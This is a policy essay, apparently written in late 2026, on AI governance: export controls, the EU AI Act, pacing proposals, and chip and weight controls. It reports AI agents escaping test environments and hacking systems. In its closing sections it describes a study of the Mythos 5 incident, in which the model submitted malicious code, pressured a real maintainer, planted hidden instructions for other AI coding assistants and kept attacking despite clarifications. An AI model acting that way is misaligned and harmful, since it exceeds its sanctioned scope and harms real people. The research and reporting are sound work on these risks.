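*The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a phone call from Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, set off the events that led to the order. The concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of one narrow method, mainly asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company also says that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

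Only Anthropic has given a detailed account, and it had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem. The government never published its letter. If the company is right about the evidence, though, its broader objection is strong. It argues that every model on the market has some narrow jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all releases.

The order most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Under that act, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs an export licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department regularly sends these "is-informed" letters to chip companies about particular buyers in China, but it had never used one so broadly. A method for finding ordinary software flaws also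 fits poorly under a power concerned with weapons of mass destruction.

The restrictions ended in stages. In late June the department let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, the company announced that it had restored Fable worldwide. At the same time, and perhaps in return, it promised to give the government future models to test before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

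Leicht describes American AI policy that summer as "a licensing regime by executive fiat". The list of approved customers in late June resembled a licence, but the original order didn't give companies a permission they could rely on, which is what makes licensing tolerable for them. Anthropic had worked with the US government and Britain's AISI to test Fable's safeguards before release, as part of thousands of hours of testing, but still had no assurance that it could keep selling the model.

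Bullock objects mainly to the procedure. Even if the danger was real, officials had to improvise with powers that Congress had not designed for AI, and Anthropic had no formal way to contest the decision. Some observers also suspected that officials held a grudge, because in February the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A published standard would have made that suspicion easier to test.

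The order also worked partly by accident. It covered foreigners, and Anthropic cut off Americans as well only because it could not otherwise be sure of complying. A developer that could check every user's nationality might have kept its American customers. Export law would also do little about a model that an American company used only internally with American staff. Leicht describes US policy as harsh at times but hands-off once developers decide to use their best models only internally.

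Even without a licensing law, the government could remove a product from hundreds of millions of users in an evening. However, it had no way to decide in advance which models to remove, or to explain the decision afterwards. Anthropic agreed that the state should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

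### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a statute of this kind, although it does not require a licence. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation on the model, give information about it to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of some free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

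The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, including with simulated attacks, and reduce any systemic risks it finds. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could owe $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for violating SB 53.

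The EU requires testing and can block a model after release, but a provider does not need approval to launch one. If the Commission wants to fine a provider, the provider has the right to see the preliminary findings, respond to them, and challenge the decision in the EU's courts, protections that Anthropic did not have in June.

As part of the turn to innovation, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act and postpone its rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The proposal left the main duties on general-purpose models in place. The Commission needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to change the law, whereas Trump revoked EO 14110 in a day.

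On 4 December 2026, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The outcome may depend on whether the incidents fall under the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think they do. If they are right, the EU's law has much the same gap as American export controls, because it does little to regulate unreleased models.

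The alternative reading is that an attack on another company's servers is no longer a test, whatever the developer intended. The Commission will have to argue that in public and perhaps in court, which will take far longer than the few hours Washington took to shut down Fable. Speed matters if a model is helping someone attack hospitals. An emergency power with court review afterwards would combine speed with legal scrutiny, but neither the US nor the EU has quite that arrangement for AI.

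### Proposals to slow down development

In July 2026 the American debate about releasing models widened to include how fast they are built. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories were worried about AI systems doing more and more of the research that produces their successors.

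On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with access like an employee's, having democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls. Altman agreed within hours. Three days later, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Congress and Trump were in no hurry. At the White House on 29 September, the leading developers signed a voluntary accord that also supported placing evaluators inside companies.

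Amodei then asked for a law. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation with five elements:

1. compulsory risk assessments;
2. testing and audits by outsiders;
3. evaluators inside the companies;
4. speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people;
5. measures to pace the frontier as a whole.

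He suggested a 60-to-90-day wait before a company could use a new model to develop the next one, and said the government should be able to block training as well as releases. He thought the voluntary accord was not enough, because "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

The wait would limit how fast the process that worries Amodei could go. A company could go through at most about six generations of models a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait, and fewer once the time to build each model is counted. The rule would also apply to unreleased models, which neither export controls nor a licence for release would cover well. But it would require inspectors who could tell whether a company's researchers were using a model, which is presumably one reason he wants evaluators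 inside the companies.

He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. OpenAI's Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published their own proposal the same day. They want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and they want companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. This is close to licensing, which Altman supported in 2023 and turned against in 2025.

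### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that a large laboratory with one family of models can afford the fixed costs of audits and resident evaluators, but the many small companies that adapt models for business customers cannot.

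The objection depends on whom the law would cover. Sacks's October complaint about the bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations is more specific, and partly right. A model that uses 300 billion parameters for each token passes that threshold after training on about 5.6 trillion tokens. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will be able to train such models, so a fixed threshold that covers only the leaders today will cover others later. Sacks said at the time that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if Congress limited them to true frontier companies. A revenue test like California's, or a threshold that rises with the frontier, would meet much of his objection.

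A higher threshold would create its own problem by exempting some smaller models built by start-ups. As VandeHei and Allen note in reply to Sacks, safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Supporters of binding rules have to decide which problem is worse, and the dangers Amodei describes, such as AI that speeds up its own development, are concentrated in the few companies with the most computing power.

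The 60-to-90-day wait is hard to explain as regulatory capture, at least on its own, because it would mainly burden companies that use their strongest models to build the next ones, including Anthropic. Audits and risk assessments fit Sacks's description better because they don't cost less for smaller companies. Still, rules that slow everyone equally could help preserve the current leader's position.

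Other critics share some of Sacks's suspicion but want more regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is wrong to say that no regulation is needed, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. On this view, the companies' self-interest is a reason for Congress to write its own bill.

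Amodei acknowledges that critics have for years accused him of seeking regulatory capture because he supports regulation. Doubts about his motives don't determine whether the plan is sound, and several parts of it had been proposed before. Blumenthal and Hawley, for example, proposed independent audits in 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller.

Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He considers developers responsible for the safety of their products, and told CBS that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). The EU's revised liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, will make it easier to see how well product liability works for software.

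Liability has advantages. It needs no compute threshold, it applies to both small and large companies, and it lets the developer, which knows the model best, decide how to make it safe. But a court can act only after someone has been harmed, notices the harm and can prove its cause. Australia did not learn for almost three months that an OpenAI agent had broken into its Medicare portal. And if a model contributed to a catastrophe, the damages could exceed everything its developer owned, so the threat of a lawsuit would do least to deter the largest risks.

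## Controls on chips, cloud access and model weights

Before the Commerce Department used export law to force two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026, it had mostly used that law to keep advanced chips out of China. Officials had always justified the chip controls on security grounds, so these controls are a good test of how much that justification protected a policy. Trump's officials dropped the broadest of them, Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. They kept its main aim of denying China the best chips but abandoned most of its conditions for the rest of the world.

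### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have done

Commerce published the rule on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office. The reasons are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Officials feared that advanced models could help amateurs build weapons of mass destruction, support hacking and make mass surveillance easier. Chinese companies had also been buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries, so the bureau wanted a say over sales everywhere. It introduced a worldwide licence requirement, with exceptions that depended on the buyer's country:

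- Buyers from 18 allies, among them Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could get chips without a licence if they promised not to pass them on.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained almost completely shut out.
- All other countries, including India, Brazil and Poland, got quotas.

The quotas counted total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. Nvidia's H200 chip has a TPP of about 15,800. Each country's default quota for 2025 through 2027 was 790 million TPP in total, or about 50,000 H200s. The bureau could double it for governments that promised to protect the chips. A single cluster of 50,000 H200s running at full speed would take about 23 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the quota allowed serious AI work. But the bureau expected the leading developers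 to keep increasing the scale of their training several-fold each year.

Suppose an Indian company had wanted 100,000 H200s in early 2026. India's quota would have been too small, but the company could have applied to become a "validated end user", with a separate limit of about 120,000 chips in India at that point. The bureau set these limits to stay roughly 12 months behind the largest training clusters. In return, according to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the company would have had to:

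- meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity and the vetting of staff;
- remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from its supply chain;
- report the chips at each of its sites twice a year and give the US government a list of its customers;
- let American officials audit its records and buildings;
- get permission before training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

American cloud companies could get a single authorisation for most of the world, but they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. They could put no more than 7% in any one country outside the allied group.

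The rule also contained the first American export controls on model weights. Anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them endlessly and remove the safeguards, so the bureau planned to refuse most requests to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies from the United States and the 18 allies were exempt if they stored the weights securely and outside embargoed countries. The control also applied to weights that foreign companies had trained on American chips.

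The bureau exempted open-weight models because it thought their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models that were no better than the best open one, since nobody would need to steal them. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models as open models improved. It did not restrict foreigners from using American models over the internet.

The bureau defended the rule partly on safety grounds, arguing that if weights and large clusters spread in stages, researchers would have time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards. The rule was mainly a security measure, but it would also have served some of the purposes of the measures that Trump revoked along with EO 14110.

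### Why Trump's officials dropped it

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), dated 13 May, gives two main reasons for the rescission: the rule's requirements would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies, and they would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Seven Republican senators had similarly warned in April that countries facing American restrictions would turn to cheap Chinese substitutes, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

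The diplomatic objection has some merit, since Poland and Portugal are NATO members but were not among the 18 allies. The warning about Chinese substitutes is harder to assess, because it depends on how good those substitutes were and how many China could make. The quotas would hardly have affected small buyers, since any company outside the embargoed countries could get about 1,700 H200s a year without a licence.

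Neither objection has much to do with model weights, which the bureau did not mention in its announcement. The weight controls seem to have ended mainly because they were part of a rule that officials disliked for other reasons.

The same day, the bureau issued three guidance documents about China. It warned companies that using certain Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend, could break American law. It also warned against letting American chips be used to train Chinese AI models, and explained how to spot buyers who might divert chips to China. Jenner & Block describe the guidance as largely a restatement of existing policy. The documents contained no new conditions for data centres in India or Brazil.

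### Eighteen months without a replacement

The Bureau of Industry and Security promised a simpler rule but was slow to produce one. Meanwhile, on 15 January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse licences to export the H200 and similar chips to China itself. The bureau now reviews applications case by case, provided that exports to China and Macau do not delay American orders and stay below half the number of the same chips shipped to American customers.

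This cap could allow far more chips than Biden's quotas would have. If American customers had received 200,000 H200s, the cap for China would be 100,000, twice the default three-year quota Biden had planned for India. The bureau can still refuse any application. Sellers must also have an independent American laboratory test the chips and must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. A version of Biden's customer lists has therefore returned as a condition for selling to China.

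In late February the administration circulated a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation", the successor to the Diffusion Rule. A government agenda quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) described the goal as a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI abroad securely. Freifeld of Reuters reported that, for exports of 200,000 chips or more, officials had considered requiring the buyer's country to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees. The Commerce Department had said on 5 March that its new rules would not resemble Biden's "burdensome" framework, but people familiar with the draft told Freifeld that it also seemed quite burdensome.

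Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason. A former official thought the administration was divided over how to combine AI dominance with national security.

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, to examine how Commerce had set aside Biden's Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. GAO's decision of 12 May, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), found that the rule remained legally in effect, but did not require Commerce to enforce it. The decision also found that the announcement not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress.

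The confusion also affected controls that Trump wanted to keep. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' operations anywhere in the world. Biden's officials had moved that requirement into the part of the regulations that Trump's officials then stopped enforcing, and by May 2026 exporters were asking whether it still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that it did.

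### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could often rent chips that stayed in Malaysia or Singapore and have only the results sent to China. The bureau had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

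On 19 November 2026 a new rule closed much of this gap. It requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H200s) to companies from China or other embargoed countries. A cluster of that size running at full speed would need more than four years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold also covers customers far too small to train a frontier model. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

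The bureau also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it considered diversion more likely there. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. Trump's officials had criticised Biden for ranking countries, but they then treated some friendly countries as riskier than others. But their list is much shorter than Biden's, and a company in Poland no longer faces a quota.

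The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on weights. Those controls nearly fit the definition of a stranded proposal because they were detailed enough to take effect, they lost government backing when the administration turned to innovation, and no other government body has adopted them.

Commerce's treatment of AI models in 2026 was therefore nearly the reverse of Biden's plan. Biden's officials would have controlled where companies stored the weights but let foreigners use the models online. In June 2026 Commerce temporarily stopped foreigners from using two models, and in November it removed the only export control written specifically for weights. It can still restrict a particular company's exports by letter, as it did with Anthropic, but developers have no standing rule on which weights they may send abroad or how to protect them.

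### Identifying cloud customers

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. This would have given officials a chance to notice a worrying project early, whatever country the customer came from.

There is no sign that Commerce has finished this rule since Trump's freeze on new regulations. The duty to identify customers had a firmer basis than the duty to report large training runs, because it rested on an order Trump signed on his last full day in office in January 2021, while the reporting duty came from Biden's EO 14110. Commerce could therefore revive the customer identification duty without restoring any Biden policy.

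The November rule covers part of what the 2024 proposal would have covered. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The 2024 proposal would also have applied to machines in the United States and to customers from countries that are not under embargo, such as Switzerland. A criminal group that rented computing power through a Swiss company would worry people who care about misuse in general more than people whose main concern is China.

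Congress may extend export controls to computing power rented over the internet. The House has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would do so.

### Checking where a chip is

In its July 2025 action plan, the White House asked agencies to look into location verification, a way of checking that chips have not ended up in countries such as China. Under Biden, companies applying to become validated end users already had to explain how they would show that their chips had not left the approved country, for example with "ping times to nearby secure servers". One bill now in the Senate would ask the Commerce Department to track AI chips.

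The method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip, which the chip can use to sign messages.
2. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of a signal's round trip between a server and a chip allows at most 100 kilometres between them. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away by cable, or 750 kilometres if the signal travelled through the air. Shenzhen, in China, is about 2,500 kilometres away, so a reply by cable from there would take at least 25 milliseconds.

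A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is near the server, but a slow one could mean either that the chip has moved or that the network is congested. The test also works poorly near borders, since a chip in northern Vietnam and one in southern China can be equally far from the same server. Someone who extracts a chip's key can reply from a small device near the server while the chip is in another country. A chip that is offline does not reply at all, which is a reason to send an inspector but does not show where the chip has gone.

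Even a perfect location check would not reveal who is using a chip or for what. For example, Megaspeed, a Singapore company under criminal investigation in the United States, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and investigators suspect that it also diverted Nvidia chips to China. Location checks could have helped establish whether any chips had left Malaysia, but identifying the customers who used the rest requires records from the data centre, so location checks and customer identification complement each other.

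### Selling chips widely or denying them to rivals

Officials under both Biden and Trump said they wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI, but that goal supports two opposing policies. One is to sell American chips to as many countries as possible, so that the world builds on American technology and Chinese chipmakers struggle to find customers. The other is to treat computing power as the American advantage and keep it away from rivals, even if American companies lose sales.

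| Control | If the aim is to sell widely | If the aim is to deny rivals | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotas and data-centre conditions for most countries | Harmful, because buyers may choose Chinese chips | Useful, because chips are harder to divert | Repealed; narrower licence requirements for some countries |
| Controls on exporting weights | A burden on companies that serve customers abroad | Useful against theft | Repealed |
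| Ban on selling H200s to China | Harmful, because Nvidia loses a large market | Useful | Replaced by case-by-case review with a cap |
| Licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies | Harmful to cloud companies in Southeast Asia | Useful | In force |
| Location verification | Useful if it replaces stricter conditions, harmful if buyers distrust the chips | Useful against smuggling | Under discussion in Congress |
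| Identification of foreign cloud customers | A cost for American cloud companies | Useful | Unfinished for American companies; partly required overseas |

Location verification is the only control in the table that could appeal to both sides. An official who wants to sell 100,000 chips to Malaysia could accept the risk more easily if there were a way to check that the chips were still there. But foreign governments may not want chips that report their location to an American server, and Chinese competitors would surely point this out to customers.

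The administration has not settled on either policy. In the January rule, it tried to combine them by allowing companies to sell China good chips, but not the best ones, and only in proportion to American sales. Supporters can argue that this earns money for American chipmakers and keeps Chinese developers dependent on them. Critics can reply that any H200 in China can also be used to train Chinese models.

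By November the advocates of denial had gained influence. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had led Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. When Commerce released its rule on remote access, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

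Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed the control to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. Trump left for Asia the same day, expecting to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year. If his account is right, the timing of even a narrow control on China depended partly on diplomacy.

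## Risks that the security framing leaves out

Controls on chip sales to China survived in some form partly because officials could name an adversary. Several of the harms that governments promised in 2023 to study involve no adversary. If a hiring program marks down women's applications, probably nobody intended it to, and if an AI agent breaks into a server unrelated to its task, no human hacker directed it.

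### What counts as a security risk

Weapons and cyberattacks are clearly security risks, but the British government counted others too. In the letter explaining AISI's new name, Kyle included fraud and child sexual abuse, which are crimes but don't usually threaten the state. He excluded bias, even though discrimination at work is also illegal in Britain. He kept loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against their operators' intentions, which doesn't require a human culprit.

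The severity of a risk explains his choices better than whether anyone intends harm. The letter describes the institute's subject as "the most serious risks", which is a workable rule as long as people agree on what is serious. Agreement can be hard to reach on misinformation. A chatbot that gives voters the wrong polling date could keep as many people from voting as a foreign government's campaign of forged documents, but the campaign is plainly a security matter and the chatbot probably isn't.

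### Bias and misinformation at the British institute

In its 2023 founding paper for the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), the UK Government set out four areas for the institute's first tests: misuse, societal impacts, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. Societal impacts included biased outputs, discrimination, privacy, psychological harm and trust in institutions. Misuse included large disinformation campaigns, weapons and hacking. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promised work on "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme ones, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In its February 2024 progress report, UK AISI announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, was joining to lead the work on societal impacts.

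A year later, Kyle told MPs in a written statement that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". The founding paper contradicts this, but the institute's published work gives it some support. *Updates on AISI's work* lists the institute's blog posts since early 2024, and no title or summary mentions bias or discrimination, before or after the renaming. The blog is not a complete record, but Britain seems mainly to have given up a plan to test frontier models for bias rather than an established programme.

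Misinformation fared better. In September 2025 the institute published a large study of whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, and in December it published a study in *Science* of how AI models persuade people. A paper on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, followed in April 2026. In June the institute released a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. It lists all four under "Human Influence", a heading that has so far been less politically contentious than "misinformation".

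The government had a reasonable case for dropping bias from the institute's work. Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the institute's staff were scientists and should not be deciding what counts as discrimination. In his letter, he pointed to his department's Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias, and its AI assurance programme, which checks that organisations adopt AI responsibly. The government had favoured a similar division of work before it renamed the institute. Ahead of the Bletchley summit in 2023, it said that existing international and domestic processes were the best place to deal with misinformation, bias and job losses. There is also a practical argument for the change. Universities can test chatbots for bias without secret knowledge, but the founding paper says that some national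 security tests require such knowledge, so only governments can run them.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told The Independent that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms. He cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact said that ignoring training data could leave important decisions to the largest internet platforms.

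A test can settle part of this dispute. Suppose an auditor gives a hiring model 1,000 applications from men and 1,000 equally good ones from women, and the model recommends 400 of the men and 300 of the women. Women's success rate is then 75% of men's. Calculating that figure takes no political judgement, but deciding whether it is acceptable does, so Kyle is partly right. The institute could have reported the figure and left that decision to ministers and the courts. It already does much the same with hacking, since its founders said it would neither declare systems safe nor decide on releases.

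The critics' best argument may be about access to models before release. AISI can examine some models at that stage, but Kyle's letter includes no such access for the programmes that were supposed to handle bias. Those programmes can help an employer check a tool it wants to buy, but they are less likely to find a flaw while the developer can still easily fix it.

A narrower remit does not guarantee stricter testing of the risks that remain. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, welcomed the prospect of research into the risks of using frontier models for defence, but warned against superficial checks "under the banner of security" that would approve systems before they were ready. She wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry.

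### Two meanings of bias in the United States

The American government kept talking about bias but changed what it meant by the word. In March 2025, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, NIST told partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and to prioritise "reducing ideological bias" instead. Fairness researchers usually study whether a system treats groups of people differently, whereas ideological bias concerns the political slant of its answers.

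In July, the White House's action plan proposed deleting references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is voluntary, so companies could still test for discrimination after the change. The deletions matter more where other rules depend on the framework. Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, for example, required companies to take reasonable care when AI helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and offered a defence to those that followed the framework. Federal officials could therefore weaken a state law in practice by revising the framework.

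Opponents are contesting Colorado's law in court. Trump also criticized it in his December 2025 order against state AI laws, arguing that a ban on unequal outcomes might force models to produce false results. The order's litigation task force can challenge laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs", as the German Marshall Fund notes. That objection makes sense for a chatbot answering a factual question, but less so for hiring, where there is often no single true answer to who deserves an interview.

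Other protections remain at lower levels of government. New York City, for example, requires companies to have hiring tools audited for bias before using them. But a city can only protect people in its jurisdiction, and an audit of one employer's tool doesn't examine the frontier model the vendor may have built it on.

Some of Biden's work also survived inside the federal government. Two memos from the White House budget office require agencies to have compliance plans, human oversight and risk management for "high-impact AI", in language similar to Biden's. In May 2025 Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Websites must remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. The action plan proposed federal guidelines on deepfakes. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*,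 Bullock (2025) praised the plan's suggestions for helping courts deal with fabricated evidence.

These measures protect identifiable victims, courts, or people affected by government decisions. The federal government has shown less interest in a false story that slightly misleads millions of people, or in a private company's model that makes thousands of slightly unfair decisions. Such harms affect each person only a little and often nobody is obviously to blame, so the security framing gives officials little reason to act.

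### Loss of control in British and American policy

Loss of control fits the security framing badly for another reason. The damage may look exactly like a cyberattack, but it results from how the developer trained and supervised the model, so arresting criminals and keeping chips from China do not address the cause.

Britain kept loss of control in scope. On the day he announced the institute's new name, Kyle said in Munich that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic" and that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control.

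The American action plan addressed loss of control indirectly, by supporting research on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, and on control, which limits the harm a model can do even if it misbehaves. Bullock notes that the plan justified the interpretability work as important for defence and national security. Military commanders will hesitate to use a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. Research for that purpose can also help prevent loss of control, but it does not make any agency responsible for checking whether a particular model is likely to evade its operators.

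The hacking benchmarks under EO 14409 did not fully measure the risk of loss of control, which also depends on how a model tends to behave when nobody has asked it to attack. A model that ignores its instructions could fall below the order's threshold while a more skilled model that follows them meets it.

| Harm | AISI's 2023 plan | AISI since the renaming | US action plan of 2025 | Tests under EO 14409 |
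|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | A priority | Excluded | Remove diversity from NIST's framework; avoid ideological bias | Not covered |
| Misinformation and deception | A priority | Studies of persuasion and voters | Remove misinformation from the framework; guidelines on deepfakes | Not covered |
| Loss of control | A priority | Continuing research and tests | Research on interpretability and control | Covered only through hacking ability |

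Tests before release may also miss some of these problems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before using agents widely inside the company, but that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. The institute therefore favours releasing models in stages, monitoring them in operation and renewing permission to use them, which a 30-day review of hacking skills does not provide for.

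### What AISI learned from Mythos 5

The most detailed evidence that AISI still studies loss of control is its investigation of the July 2026 incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The institute had given the model "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, as was normal for these tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organisations.

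In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code, pressured the project's maintainer, and left hidden instructions for other AI coding assistants. In its written reasoning, the model called the people involved "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. When UK AISI disclosed the incident in August, it could not yet tell how far the model had treated the situation as fictional.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to find out. An AI agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary, so the researchers could change what the model "knew" by editing that summary:

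1. They took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated.
2. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator producing the responses so that nothing reached the internet.
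4. Separately, they asked it directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

Once given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but it continued the attack in every run even with all 16. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

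This makes it unlikely that the model simply misunderstood. The researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning" because the model's mistakes consistently favoured finishing the task. They catalogued 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence, although many human programmers also keep such files. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, which was the real date. None of the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

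"Motivated" is a loose description here. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for completing tasks even when their reasoning was wrong, but they didn't have enough detail about Anthropic's training to confirm this. The gap between the models' answers and actions also depended partly on the question. Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where their answers acknowledged harm to real people, but when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models.

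A second experiment tested whether the incident was a fluke. The researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping, when it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
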